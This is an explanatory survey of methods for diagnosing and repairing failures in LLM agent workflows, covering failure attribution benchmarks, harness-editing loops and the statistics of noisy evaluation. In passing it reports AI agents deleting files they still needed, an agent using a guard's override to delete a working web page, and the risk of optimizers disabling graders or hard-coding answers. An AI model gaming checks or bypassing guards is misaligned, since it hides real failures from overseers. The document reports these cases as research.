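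DeFA first maps which steps used information from which others. It then lists suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and compares the candidates. In one trace, a web agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared it with a second ranking but overlooked the film *Demon Slayer*, so at step 19 the system answered that the rankings shared five films instead of six. DeFA traced the wrong answer back to step 16, as the annotators had. When Deng and colleagues withheld the links between errors from the final judgement but kept the same candidate steps, step accuracy fell to 40.2%.

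How much DeFA's lead matters for repair depends on how precise the diagnosis has to be. With GLM-5.2, reading the whole trace at once found the exact step in only 17.9% of runs, but it came within one step in 46.7% and within three steps in 68.5%. DeFA came within three steps in 71.7%, only slightly more. A near miss may be good enough if the proposer also reads the surrounding steps, but not if the neighbouring step belongs to another agent and the loop edits that agent's prompt. Long traces remain a problem, since DeFA found the exact step in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps.

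*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that larger models were not consistently better at attributing failures on the Who&When benchmark. On the hand-built system's traces, closed commercial models did only modestly better than much smaller open ones.

### Injected errors make diagnosis look easier

Annotating real failures is slow, so researchers also create them deliberately. For Who&When Pro, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs that *ReCast* (2026) describes in detail, researchers injected one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that failed as a result. This makes it possible to identify the responsible step with much more confidence. On 300 text-only runs from this benchmark, DeFA found the exact step 80.3% of the time but identified the type of error only 41.0% of the time.

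However, injected errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that reads each step of the agent's reasoning separately. It still found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of the runs from two systems in Who&When Pro. In one of these systems, a game-playing agent called ALFAgent, the written reasoning stopped at the injected error in 310 of 311 runs, so anyone could find the error by looking for the last step with reasoning.

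Models trained on these labels learned the shortcut. Small models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the ALFAgent runs scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which did not have this training, lost at most 9 points.

Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes injected and natural failures. A classifier given only the words of the current turn was right on 65.7% of the injected failures and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1% and 54.5%. A benchmark's mix of the two kinds can therefore determine which method looks better. Repair loops mostly deal with natural failures, so scores on injected errors, including CE-Graph's, are weak evidence that a loop will diagnose its own failures correctly. *RecordRoute* (2026) sensibly uses injected failures to study its components and natural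 ones to test how well it locates errors.

### Root causes in platform-built workflows

A diagnosis has to identify why a step failed as well as which step it was, because the same step can fail for several reasons that need different edits. AgentFail, a dataset of 307 logs that Ma and colleagues collected, includes both the trace and the reason for each failure.

The logs come from ten workflows, five on each platform, for jobs such as fixing code, planning trips and answering product questions. Three annotators sorted the failures into 16 root causes. Seven concern a single agent, such as a formatting error or a poor prompt; seven concern the workflow, such as a missing input check or an endless loop; and two concern the platform, such as an unavailable service. The most common causes, each with more than fifty cases, were limits in the model's knowledge or reasoning and defects in prompt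 design.

The team also tested its labels by trying repairs. For each cause, experts designed a fix and applied it both to failures with that label and to failures with other labels. The matching fix worked best, repairing 90.1% of formatting errors and 95.6% of cases where the content of a response was off target. But some mismatched fixes also worked, such as a fix for limited knowledge that sometimes repaired a formatting error. A successful repair is therefore good evidence for a diagnosis, but not proof. The test also covered only the more frequent half of the failures, so the labels for rare causes have less support.

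Language models did poorly at naming these causes. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, were right in 8.3% to 13.0% of cases when they described the cause in their own terms, and in 24.1% to 33.6% when they were given the list of 16 causes with definitions. According to Ma and colleagues, the models often detected the later errors but failed to trace them back to the step that triggered them.

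In a separate experiment, the researchers introduced one defect at a time into working workflows. Bad prompts mostly led to poor answers, while formatting errors mostly stopped the run. Collecting failures only from crash reports would therefore yield many formatting errors and few bad prompts, even though bad prompts are among the most common causes of failure in AgentFail.

### Ways of grouping failures

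*Self-Harness* groups failures by exact agreement. Its failure signature for run i has three parts:

φᵢ = (cᵢ, qᵢ, mᵢ)

Here c is the final cause that the grader reports, such as a timeout or a missing file, q is how the agent's behaviour contributed to that result, and m is the underlying behaviour in general terms, such as repeating a failed command. Two failures join the same group only if all three parts match. This makes each group easy to inspect, and it works with a handful of failures, whereas CE-Graph's mixture model needs far more. However, the labels depend on a language model's analysis of each trace. If the model describes the same behaviour as "endless exploration" in one run and "failure to start work" in another, exact matching separates them. CE-Graph's embedding clusters would probably keep those two together, but they can also merge failures that merely sound alike.

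Two timeouts show why the third part of the signature matters. Imagine two runs that both exceed their time limit. In the first, the agent spends its time on large downloads. GLM-5 had this problem on a Terminal-Bench build task in the *Self-Harness* experiments. In the second, the agent calls the same repair module again and again, as happened in a program-verification task that Chang and colleagues studied. The signatures might look like this:

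| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Final cause (c) | Timeout | Timeout |
| Role of the behaviour (q) | Used up the time | Used up the time |
| Underlying behaviour (m) | Waits for slow downloads | Repeats an unsuitable repair |
| Suitable edit | Try another source after a download stalls | Send this kind of error to another module |

A loop that grouped runs only by the grader's verdict would find one failure mode and might raise the time limit. That could let the download finish, but it probably wouldn't help the second agent, since *CodeTracer* (2026) found that giving coding agents more iterations mostly prolonged their unproductive loops. After its repairs, the GLM-5 agent changed strategy when it saw timeouts and checked other sources early. In the verification task, STRACE traced the endless loop to an earlier routing decision, and correcting it let the agent finish.

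A loop can also sort failures into a fixed taxonomy. The best-known is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which, as Ma and colleagues summarise it, attributes failures to flawed specifications, misalignment between agents and weak verification. According to *CatchBench* (2026), MAST classifies complete traces. With a fixed list, a team can count the failures in each category after every round and see which counts fall. But the categories are broad. "Weak verification" could cover both an agent that never checks its output file and one that checks the wrong file, and the two need different edits. A fixed list also has no category for kinds of failure its designers never saw.

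STRACE looks for patterns across the whole batch before it examines individual traces. A language model reads the agent's source code and maps which modules depend on which. It then writes a parser that records the errors at each module in every trace and finds recurring paths, such as a module that keeps calling the same tool. STRACE groups the traces by these patterns and by how often the errors lead to failure, and keeps a few examples from each group.

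STRACE then looks for causes. Starting from the module where the failure became visible, it follows the dependencies backwards, drops every step that couldn't have influenced the failure, and looks for the first faulty decision among the remaining steps. In a study of 25 selected traces, this moved the blame to an earlier module in 12 of them. If those corrections were right, a loop that edited the module where the error appeared would have edited the wrong one in nearly half the cases. Chang and colleagues give no independent labels to check the corrections against.

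The complete system raised the success rate on VeruSAGE-Bench, a benchmark of formal proofs about real software, from 42.5% to 58.5%. The strongest competitor, GEPA, reached 47.2%. The edits used 80% of the tasks in each project, and these scores come from the other 20%. Chang and colleagues describe no separate validation set for accepting edits.

Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing good examples. In an ablation, the full system scored 56%. Without trace filtering, it scored 46% and cost almost three times as much to run. Without the root-cause search, it scored 54%, a difference of only one task if the ablation used 50 test tasks, as a related experiment did.

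### FlowFixer: checking each step against a specification

*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowFixer, a later system from the AgentFail team that diagnoses failures and repairs them. FlowFixer converts each failed trace into a standard format. For every node, a language model then writes assertions, which are small conditions that a program can check. Existence assertions require that an output is present. Temporal assertions require that steps ran in the right order. Causal assertions cover relationships between steps, for example that a travel plan stays within the user's budget.

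FlowFixer checks the assertions against the recorded outputs and gives each node a suspicion score. The score rises with the share of assertions the node violated and is higher for nodes early in the workflow, because an early mistake can make every later node look faulty. A language model then chooses one of 16 root causes for the most suspicious node, which determines the type of repair.

One workflow had to plan a summer trip to Iceland, but its plan included unsuitable activities and no hotels. The final node produced the bad plan, but the assertions exposed a fault in an earlier node, which had split the request into smaller tasks without mentioning the summer dates or accommodation. FlowFixer attributed the fault to a poor prompt and added instructions to keep the user's constraints when splitting the request.

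Ma and colleagues tested FlowFixer, running on GPT-5.2, on the 307 AgentFail cases and 136 new ones from a third platform, n8n. It found the node responsible for the failure in 84.4% of cases and identified the correct root cause in 87.9% of those, so it got both right in about 74% of all cases. It repaired 71.3% of the failures, compared with 59.4% for the best competing method.

The 84.4% isn't directly comparable with DeFA's 52.7% on Who&When. Platform workflows consist of named nodes with explicit connections, so there are fewer places to look for the fault, and FlowFixer can revise a diagnosis after a repair fails. It also keeps a record of earlier attempts and of lessons from other cases. Without this record, its accuracy on nodes dropped to 55.1%. The repair success rate counts the repairs FlowFixer accepts, and it accepts a repair when the workflow succeeds on the inputs that exposed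 the failure. The repaired workflows weren't tested on a separate set of requests, so it's unknown whether they handle others.

The language model infers the assertions from the task and the workflow, so if it misinterprets what the user wanted, the program will check for the wrong condition.

### PROTEA: working backwards from the right answer

Kawamura, Waki and Tateno (2026), in *PROTEA*, address a common practical problem. A company may know what the final answer should be, but few have written down the correct output for every step in between. PROTEA has a language model fill in these missing references by working backwards. For each node v, the model considers the node's instructions, what the next nodes need from it and the correct final answer, and writes the output that v should have produced. Another model call compares this with the actual output on several criteria, and PROTEA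 combines the results:

s(v) = Σ_d w_d σ_d(v)

where σ_d(v) is the score on criterion d, between 0 and 1, and the weights w_d add up to 1. By default, a node passes at 0.8, gets a warning between 0.55 and 0.8, and fails below that.

In the refund workflow, the correct final message might confirm a $40 refund. The confirmation node can send that message only if the refund node reports a successful payment, so the refund node's expected output is a payment receipt. Its actual output is an error message, so the node fails. The developer can start with the refund node, although the best edit might be a check in the next node.

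The model that writes the expected outputs has seen the final answer, so it may include information that a node had no access to, or mark down a different but equally good route to the answer. PROTEA lets developers read and change the expected outputs, which should catch some of these mistakes.

In two workflows close to production use at Sony, developers used PROTEA to find weak nodes and approve new prompts. Accuracy in a document-checking workflow rose from 64.3% to 83.9%. In a recommendation workflow, the share of cases with a suitable item among the top five suggestions rose from 30% to 38%. Kawamura and colleagues don't report whether the scored cases also guided the prompt changes, so the gains may not carry over to new cases. They also didn't include a comparison group of developers working without PROTEA, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from its diagnoses.

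### What a wrong diagnosis costs

The experiments have produced different results. Deng and colleagues added DeFA's diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from traces into reusable written instructions. They used 100 spreadsheet tasks to develop the instructions and another 100 to test them. In four combinations of models and starting instructions, the version with DeFA scored 6 to 15 percentage points higher than the original. A six-point gain on 100 tasks could be luck, but scores were higher in all four combinations. DeFA also provides a fuller explanation than the module it replaced, so the gain may not come only from identifying the right step more often.

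FlowFixer's ablation shows more clearly that finding the step where a failure began didn't make up for getting its cause wrong. Without its list of root causes, FlowFixer still found the right node in 80.2% of cases, but its accuracy on causes fell from 87.9% to 54.4% and its repair rate from 71.3% to 53.5%. In STRACE's ablation, removing the search for the root cause lowered performance by only two points. One possible reason for the difference is that FlowFixer's diagnosis determines what kind of repair it can try, so a wrong diagnosis rules out the right edit. STRACE's proposer reads the evidence itself and may find a cause that the diagnosis missed.

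A loop can still work with some mistakes about what caused each failure, as long as they are scattered. All three of the original methods in Who&When were unreliable on single runs, but when Zhang and colleagues added up the results for Magentic-One, each method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. This is encouraging for loops that act on groups, though it is only one system with a few agents. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. A model that always blames the step where the error becomes visible will produce a large, tidy group of failures with the wrong cause, and the group will grow as more runs are collected.

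Sometimes the fault is in the instructions an agent reads rather than in any step it takes. In one test case from *TRACE* (2026), an agent reads a file of payment instructions that gives the limit for routine approval as $50,000, when company policy sets it at $25,000. The agent receives an invoice for $45,000, follows the file and ignores two later warnings that the payment needs review. Attributing the failure to the step that ignored a warning would lead to a prompt with stricter wording about warnings. The better repair is to correct the number in the file, and a loop can find that repair only if the trace records where each instruction came from.

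### Failures that no edit can fix

Some groups of failures have no useful edit even when the diagnosis is correct. In *Self-Harness*, the proposer may skip a group if the failures seem to reflect the difficulty of a particular task, unstable results or the limits of the model. This saves effort, but it relies on the model's judgement of its own abilities.

Such failures are probably common. In AgentFail, limits in knowledge or reasoning account for more than fifty of the 307 cases. FlowFixer recommends upgrading or augmenting the model in these cases. A loop that keeps the model fixed can't upgrade it but may be able to augment it, since a search tool can supply a missing fact and a calculator can replace unreliable arithmetic. Whether a failure counts as a limit therefore depends partly on which parts of the workflow the loop may change.

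Running a task repeatedly gives a rough test of whether the model can do it. If the workflow succeeds in one run out of ten, the model can do the task at least sometimes, and an edit might make success more frequent. If all ten runs fail, the model may lack the ability, or every run may lack the same piece of information. Running a stronger model in the same workflow can help distinguish these cases. If the stronger model also fails, the problem may lie in the task or the workflow. If it succeeds, the original model may be too weak, or it may just need more explicit instructions.

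A strict grader can make a fixable failure look unfixable. Kawamura and colleagues let PROTEA revise five simple workflows automatically, and four scored higher than they did without revision. The fifth, which solved word problems, scored zero throughout. Its grader gave almost no credit for anything except the exact final number, so a prompt that helped the model get partway to the answer scored no better than one that didn't help at all.

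## Writing the edit

Once a loop has a group of failures and a suspected cause, the proposer turns them into an edit. The edits it can write depend on the evidence it reads and the parts of the workflow it may change. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) limits it to rewriting prompts. *AFlow* also lets it rearrange the steps. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (AHE; Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) give the whole harness to a coding agent, a language model that can search files, run commands and write code. *Self-Harness* falls in between, with a fixed list of settings that the proposer may edit.

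| System | What the proposer reads | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Traces, scores and written feedback from a few tasks | One prompt at a time |
| AFlow | Past changes to the chosen workflow and their results, with its answers and the correct ones | Prompts, ready-made steps and the code that connects them |
| Self-Harness | Failure patterns, passing behaviour to preserve, summaries of earlier edits | Instructions, tools, subagents and run limits |
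| AHE | A report on every task, verdicts on earlier edits, raw traces if needed | Prompts, tools, middleware, memory and other files |
| Meta-Harness | Code, scores and traces of every earlier candidate | Any harness code |

Middleware is code that runs between the model and its tools, where it can block a command or add a message.

### Summaries, traces and past attempts

Lee and colleagues estimate that testing one candidate produces about 8,000 tokens of evidence in GEPA's largest experiment and up to 10 million in their own work on Meta-Harness. The full record is usually far too long for the coding agent to read at once, so Meta-Harness stores everything as files the agent can search. On Terminal-Bench-2.0, the agent opened a median of 82 files per round. Most were earlier code and traces, in about equal numbers.

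Giving the proposer raw traces seems to be worth the effort. Lee and colleagues varied how much evidence the proposer received when searching for text-classification harnesses. With only code and scores, the median candidate reached 34.6% accuracy and the best 41.3%. Adding summaries written by a language model barely changed the median (34.9%) and lowered the best to 38.7%. With the raw traces, the median was 50.0% and the best 56.7%. These accuracies come from the search tasks, so they show that traces help a proposer improve on tasks it has seen. The result is compatible with STRACE, where filtering the traces helped, because STRACE selects good examples, whereas these summaries replaced the examples altogether.

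In *Self-Harness*, Zhang and colleagues withhold the raw logs from the proposer and give it only patterns shared across failures, so that it looks for a common mechanism instead of patching one task. This makes it harder for the proposer to copy a task's details into an edit, but also prevents it from checking whether the diagnosis is right. AHE gives its coding agent the reports first and keeps the raw traces available for checking.

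Successful runs are useful in two ways. *Self-Harness* lists passing behaviour that an edit should leave alone. AHE runs each task twice and tells its proposer to focus on tasks that passed once and failed once. Comparing the two runs shows where they diverged, and the edit can then make the choice from the successful run the default.

The record of past edits keeps the proposer from repeating a failed idea. AHE also requires a written prediction with each edit of which tasks it should fix and which it might break. The next round compares the prediction with the results and reverts edits that didn't work.

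### GEPA: one prompt at a time

GEPA starts from a workflow with simple prompts and leaves its structure fixed. It keeps separate training, validation and test sets. Each round goes as follows:

1. Choose one of the candidates in the pool.
2. Choose one of its modules (a model call with its own prompt), taking the modules in turn.
3. Run the candidate on a small batch of training tasks. Record what the module received and produced, the score, and any written feedback, such as a compiler error.
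4. Give this record to a language model, which works out what the prompt got wrong and writes a new one.
5. Run the edited candidate on the same batch. If its average score rises, add it to the pool and run it on every validation task. Otherwise, drop it.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

Always editing the best candidate so far can leave the search stuck refining one idea. GEPA instead finds the best candidates for each validation task and removes any that another candidate matches or beats on every task. It then picks one of the rest at random, with a probability proportional to the number of tasks on which it is best. Suppose candidate A passes tasks 1, 2 and 3, B passes tasks 1 and 2, and C passes only task 4. GEPA removes B because A passes every task that B does, then picks A three times in four and C one time in four.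 C has the lowest average, but GEPA keeps it because it passes a task that A fails.

Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with two alternatives on four benchmarks, using the small model Qwen3 8B. GEPA's rule raised the average test score by 12.4 points over the seed prompts, compared with 6.1 points for always editing the best candidate and 5.1 points for keeping the best four. On the instruction-following benchmark IFBench, always editing the best candidate scored 30.4%, below the seed prompt's 36.9%.

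Prompts can change a great deal. One module wrote the second search query for questions that need facts from several documents. Its seed prompt was a one-line instruction to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first result. The final prompt includes general advice for these searches. The first search often covers only one of the entities involved, so the new query should target what is missing. The prompt also includes an example about the population of the Madeira archipelago, which probably came from a training question.

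### AFlow: a tree of whole workflows

In AFlow, a workflow is a short program. The proposer can edit the program's prompts and control flow and use seven operators, which are ready-made steps such as generating an answer, reviewing and revising it, running tests, or combining several answers. The model, its temperature (how random its output is) and the output format stay fixed.

Each node of the search tree is a complete workflow, and each branch is one modification. The root is a nearly blank template. AFlow runs it five times on a fifth of the tasks, then keeps the tasks whose scores varied most between runs. This avoids spending money on tasks that always pass, but it also drops tasks that the template never solves, some of which a better-structured workflow might solve.

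In each round, AFlow picks a workflow from the template and the best ones found so far. The probability of choosing workflow i, with score sᵢ, is

P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

where n is the number of workflows to choose from and s_max is the highest score. The first term gives every workflow the same small chance, and the second favours high scores. AFlow sets λ to 0.2 and α to 0.4. With three workflows scoring 90, 88 and 80, the probabilities are about 61%, 31% and 8%. If the scores were fractions, such as 0.90, each workflow would have a chance of about a third and the scores would hardly matter, so the formula makes sense only for percentages.

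The proposer reads the history of the chosen workflow and makes one modification. AFlow runs the modified workflow five times, adds the score and the outcome of the change to the tree, and repeats this for up to 20 rounds. On GSM8K, two early rounds added operators and two later ones improved prompts. Round 5 added a reviewer that changed answers without reasoning of its own, and accuracy fell. The tree still contained the earlier workflow, so the search could continue from it.

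*AFlow* uses the tasks in its search both for training and for choosing the best workflow. It calls them a validation set, but the proposer reads the workflow's answers to them alongside the correct ones. The other four fifths of the tasks are a proper test set. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* puts the cost of one AFlow run at about $44 in 2025, with the same limit of 20 rounds.

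### Coding agents that edit the whole harness

AHE splits the harness into seven kinds of files: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware, skills (instructions that the agent loads when relevant), subagents and long-term memory. The seed harness has only a tool for running shell commands, so almost everything in the final harness comes from the loop.

In each round, AHE runs the current harness twice on every task. It then compares the results with the predictions for the last edits and reverts the edits that failed. Next, a debugging agent writes a report on each task and an overview of the whole benchmark. The coding agent reads these and edits the files, saving each logical change separately with its evidence, suspected cause and predicted effects. After ten rounds, AHE returns the harness with the highest success rate. When a harness gets a record score, however, the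 pseudocode mistakenly saves the newly edited harness instead of the one that earned the score.

Lin and colleagues ran the loop on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench-2.0 and measured the success rate on the same tasks. It rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, but this is a training result because they had no validation or test set.

Meta-Harness has fewer rules. It tests a few starting harnesses and saves their code, scores and traces. In each round, the coding agent looks through those files, decides which failures to address, and writes several new harnesses. It can build on any earlier candidate or start from scratch. The loop checks that each new harness has the right interface, runs it on the search tasks and saves all the results. At the end, it returns the candidates with the best trade-offs between accuracy and other goals, such as using less context.

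Lee and colleagues keep the loop this simple so that it will improve as coding agents do. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) gives some support for this expectation. It tests how well models improve a harness when they have to design the search themselves, and newer models generally do better.

### A library of operators or free code

The refund agent shows what a proposer can repair with each kind of access. Suppose the agent keeps confirming refunds that never went through. GEPA could add an instruction to check the payment first, but the model might not follow it. AFlow could add a review step, but the reviewer is another model call and can make the same mistake. A proposer with free access to the code could block the confirmation tool from running until the database contains the refund.

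Unrestricted code edits can also break more. One of the Meta-Harness candidates crashed before the loop could score it. More seriously, a proposer could raise the score by disabling the grader or giving the agent a larger reasoning budget. AHE therefore makes the grader, the model settings and the records of past runs read-only. Lee and colleagues point out that tricks such as hard-coded answers are at least visible in code. But their harnesses are 100 to 1,000 lines long, and AHE's shell tool grew to 1,364, so finding these tricks means reading a lot of code.

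Letting the proposer edit only prompts doesn't make it safe either. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal to search for instructions that would make a model fail at competition mathematics without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt added irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 Mini's success rate fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in. An ordinary loop doesn't search for prompts that cause failure, but this result shows that a few harmless-looking sentences can greatly reduce a model's accuracy.

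Even a small library of operators, which might help by narrowing the search, allows far too many workflows to test. Seven operators in a sequence of five steps give 7⁵ = 16,807 combinations, not counting differences in prompts. AFlow tries at most 20 workflows. Meta-Harness typically tries about 60, and a smaller re-run in *HERO* (2026) tried 12 to 33 (three per round for 4 to 11 rounds). AHE's ten rounds required 1,780 agent runs and took about 32 hours. Each of these searches covers only a tiny part of its space, so success depends mainly on how often the proposer's guesses are good.

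Operators can improve those guesses by making sure that each candidate at least runs. CE-Graph lost most of its advantage without its operator library. Without operators, AFlow still scored 93.1% on GSM8K, compared with 93.5% with them, and produced its own way of combining several answers. But the model alone already scored 92.7%, which left little for the operators to improve. *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) takes another approach, searching for a structure separately from refining its content, whereas AFlow changes both in the same tree.

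### Edits that Self-Harness kept

The proposer in *Self-Harness* can edit only the declared parts of a configuration file. These include the opening instruction, the advice on recovering from errors, and a limit on tool use that is off in the seed harness. The table shows some edits that passed the gate on Terminal-Bench-2.0, AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in real software projects.

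| Edit | Model and benchmark | General rule or convention? |
|---|---|---|
| Create a first version of the output file early | MiniMax M2.5, Terminal-Bench-2.0 | General for tasks that end in a file |
| Label images "image_url" instead of "image" | MiniMax M2.5, Terminal-Bench-2.0 | Convention of the software interface |
| Interrupt the agent after 50 tool messages | MiniMax M2.5, Terminal-Bench-2.0 | General idea with a benchmark-specific number |
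| Never repeat a failed command unchanged | Qwen3.5, Terminal-Bench-2.0 | General, with exceptions such as a dropped connection |
| Make installed tools available in later shell sessions | GLM-5, Terminal-Bench-2.0 | General for agents that work across several sessions |
| Check that the code has changed before submitting | MiniMax M2.5, SWE-bench Verified | General check, but assumes that every task needs a code change |
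| Read every page of results before acting | All three models, AppWorld | General rule |
| Give no answer when the task only asks for an action | All three models, AppWorld | Convention of the benchmark |

The edit about output files is sensible for a report or a program, because the agent can improve a draft later. It would be dangerous for the refund agent, because even its first attempt at a payment sends real money.

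The limit of 50 messages is a crude test for loops because it counts all tool messages, whether or not the agent is repeating itself. An agent that reaches the limit receives a message beginning "You appear to be stuck in a tool loop", with instructions to summarise its evidence and take the smallest remaining step, even if it is making steady progress on a long task. Fifty may be a good number for these tasks, but there is no reason to expect it to suit longer ones.

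AppWorld shows how a general rule and a convention can contribute to the same score. In one task, GLM-5 had to update records in a payment app. It read only the first page of transactions and then gave a written answer that the task hadn't asked for. The final harness tells it to read all the pages and to leave the answer empty when the task only requires an action. The rule about reading all the pages would help almost any agent that works with long lists, while the rule about empty answers helps only where the software requires them. GLM-5's success rate on the training and validation tasks together rose from 44.4% to 85.0%, but this doesn't show how much each rule contributed.

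A company's own software has many conventions, and an agent that works there should learn to follow them. Learning conventions becomes a problem when someone treats a benchmark score that depends on them as evidence of a more general improvement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the edits they kept may reflect failures specific to each benchmark.

### Small edits and coordinated ones

All these systems except Meta-Harness try to keep changes separate. GEPA rewrites one prompt at a time, AFlow makes one modification at a time, and *Self-Harness* requires each edit to address one cause and leave everything else alone. Small edits make it easier to tell why the score changed and to remove an edit that turns out to be bad.

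The log of a Meta-Harness run on Terminal-Bench-2.0 shows that combining bug fixes with other changes made the fixes harder to judge. The starting harness passed 64.4% of runs. The first two candidates each combined a plausible bug fix with a rewritten prompt, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8%. The coding agent writing the edits noticed that both prompts encouraged the agent being tested to clean up, which led it to delete files it still needed. The coding agent then restored the old prompt, kept the bug fixes, and got 63.3%. The scores are noisy, and the remaining gap of 1.1 points is only about one task in 89. After three more failures, the coding agent left the existing logic alone and added one step at the start, which lists the files and software available on the machine. This became the best candidate.

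Some faults need several changes at once. Suppose the refund tool hides payment errors and the workflow has no step that would react to one. Making the tool report errors and adding a step to handle them are each useless alone, so a gate that requires an immediate gain will reject either edit. GEPA has this problem because a new prompt must improve the score on its batch. AFlow can sometimes avoid it because a workflow that brought no gain may stay in the tree long enough for a second edit to build on it. Meta-Harness keeps every candidate, and its coding agent can also make both changes together.

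GEPA partly remedies this with an optional merge step, which combines prompts for different modules from two successful lines of candidates. Merging raised the average test score from 65.2% to 66.4% with GPT-4.1 Mini, but lowered it from 54.9% to 52.4% with Qwen3 8B. It can combine only changes that have already succeeded separately, so it doesn't help when two changes work only together.

Lin and colleagues report a coordinated repair. In an image-rendering task, the agent produced the correct file and then deleted it while tidying up. AHE added a prompt rule that results must stay in place after the final check, and a guard in the shell tool that blocks commands that would delete them. The agent had failed both runs of the task before these changes and passed both afterward. However, the guard had an override that the agent later used to delete a working web page, and another edit had to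 close this loophole.

Even this case doesn't prove that both changes were necessary, because the guard might have saved the image without the new rule. AHE stored the two edits separately, so it could revert either one, but it tested them in the same round. Finding out which one mattered would take another 178 runs for each version with one edit removed.

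## Choosing among edits by measured success rate

A proposer usually writes several edits for a group of failures, and the loop has to find out which ones help. CE-Graph runs each candidate on ten tasks that the current workflow failed and applies the one with the highest success rate. Zhang and colleagues call this score an "unbiased estimator of mass reduction", meaning that on average it equals the amount of failure the edit removes. That would be true for a single edit picked in advance, but the highest of several scores is usually partly due to luck. Some failed tasks also pass on a second run with no edit at all. Both errors inflate the score, and together they can make a useless edit look like a strong repair.

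### The estimate and its error

CE-Graph's score is a Monte Carlo estimate, which is simply an average over random trials. Let p be the probability that an edited workflow passes a random task from some group, and p̂ the share of K such tasks that it passes in one run of each. The standard error, or typical distance between the two, is

SE(p̂) = √(p(1 − p)/K)

For an edit with a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is 16 percentage points with 10 tasks, 5 with 100 and 1.6 with 1,000. An edit that passes seven out of ten tasks could have a true rate from about 40% to 90%.

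Part of this error comes from the choice of tasks, and part from the model, which may handle the same task differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two:

Var(y) = Var(pᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

where y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and pᵢ is the probability of passing task i. Running the same tasks again reduces only the second part. To reduce the first, the loop needs more tasks.

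Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next token, doesn't remove the second part either. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores for the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. One reason is that servers process many requests together. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) put 200 mathematics problems to an unchanged model twice at temperature zero, and 16 verdicts changed with 64 requests in progress at once, compared with 4 when requests ran one at a time.

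### Failures that recover without a repair

Suppose a workflow passes each of 100 tasks 60% of the time. One run produces about 40 failures. If the loop reruns the same workflow on those 40 tasks, about 24 pass, so an edit that changes nothing would appear to fix 60% of them. This is called regression to the mean, and it happens because the loop selected tasks that had failed, some of them by chance.

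Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes the effect smaller. If p̄ is the average success rate and Var(pᵢ) is the variance of the pass probabilities between tasks, the expected recovery rate is

R = p̄ − Var(pᵢ)/(1 − p̄)

If half the tasks pass 90% of the time and half pass 30% of the time, the average is still 60%, but only 37.5% of the failures pass when rerun. If 60% of the tasks always pass and the other 40% never do, none of the failures do.

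*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 75 real Python bugs. gpt-5.4-mini fixed the bug in 60% of its first attempts, the same average as in the example. Retrying the 181 failed attempts with an unchanged prompt fixed 29.8% of them. By the formula above, the pass probabilities had a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points. The larger gpt-5.4 failed less often, but 43.5% of its failures passed on retry. A better workflow can thus make chance recovery more of a problem, because a larger share of its remaining failures are on tasks it fails only sometimes.

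The remedy is a control, which means running the current workflow again on the same failed tasks and subtracting its score:

gain = p̂(edited workflow) − p̂(current workflow, new run)

The original run can't serve as the control, because it failed all of these tasks and any success on a retry would count as a gain. In the Python study, retries that included both a lesson from the failure and a digest of the test results fixed 39.8% of the bugs. That was about ten percentage points more than the control, and Ye and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant once they allowed for having tested four kinds of memory.

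One control run may not be enough to measure how often a rule produces false gains. Xu and colleagues gave an untrained model 128 attempts at each of 60 competition problems, and it never solved 25 of them. In a second round of 128 attempts, the same model solved seven of the 25, once each. These were false gains, because the model had not changed. Requiring two successes removed all seven, but across 110 such comparisons the stricter rule still produced false gains on 5.8% of the unsolved problems.

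A loop can also require a task to pass more than once before it counts a draft edit as fixing that task. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), an optimizer for agent harnesses, requires two passes. A task with a 30% chance of passing would pass twice by luck 9% of the time, and one with a 60% chance would do so 36% of the time, so the rule reduces chance recovery but doesn't replace the control.

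### The best of several noisy scores

Suppose the proposer writes eight edits that each have a true success rate of 50%, and the loop tests each on ten tasks. Each edit has a 94.5% chance of passing at most seven tasks, so the chance that all eight do is 0.945⁸, or about 64%. In the other 36% or so of such rounds, at least one of these equally good edits scores 80% or higher.

The same calculation for every possible score gives the expected best. If F(m) is the probability that one edit passes at most m tasks, then with N edits and K tasks

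E[best score] = (1/K) Σₘ (1 − F(m)ᴺ), for m from 0 to K − 1

With N = 8 and K = 10 the answer is 72%. A simpler formula comes close:

E[best score] ≈ p + κ_N √(p(1 − p)/K)

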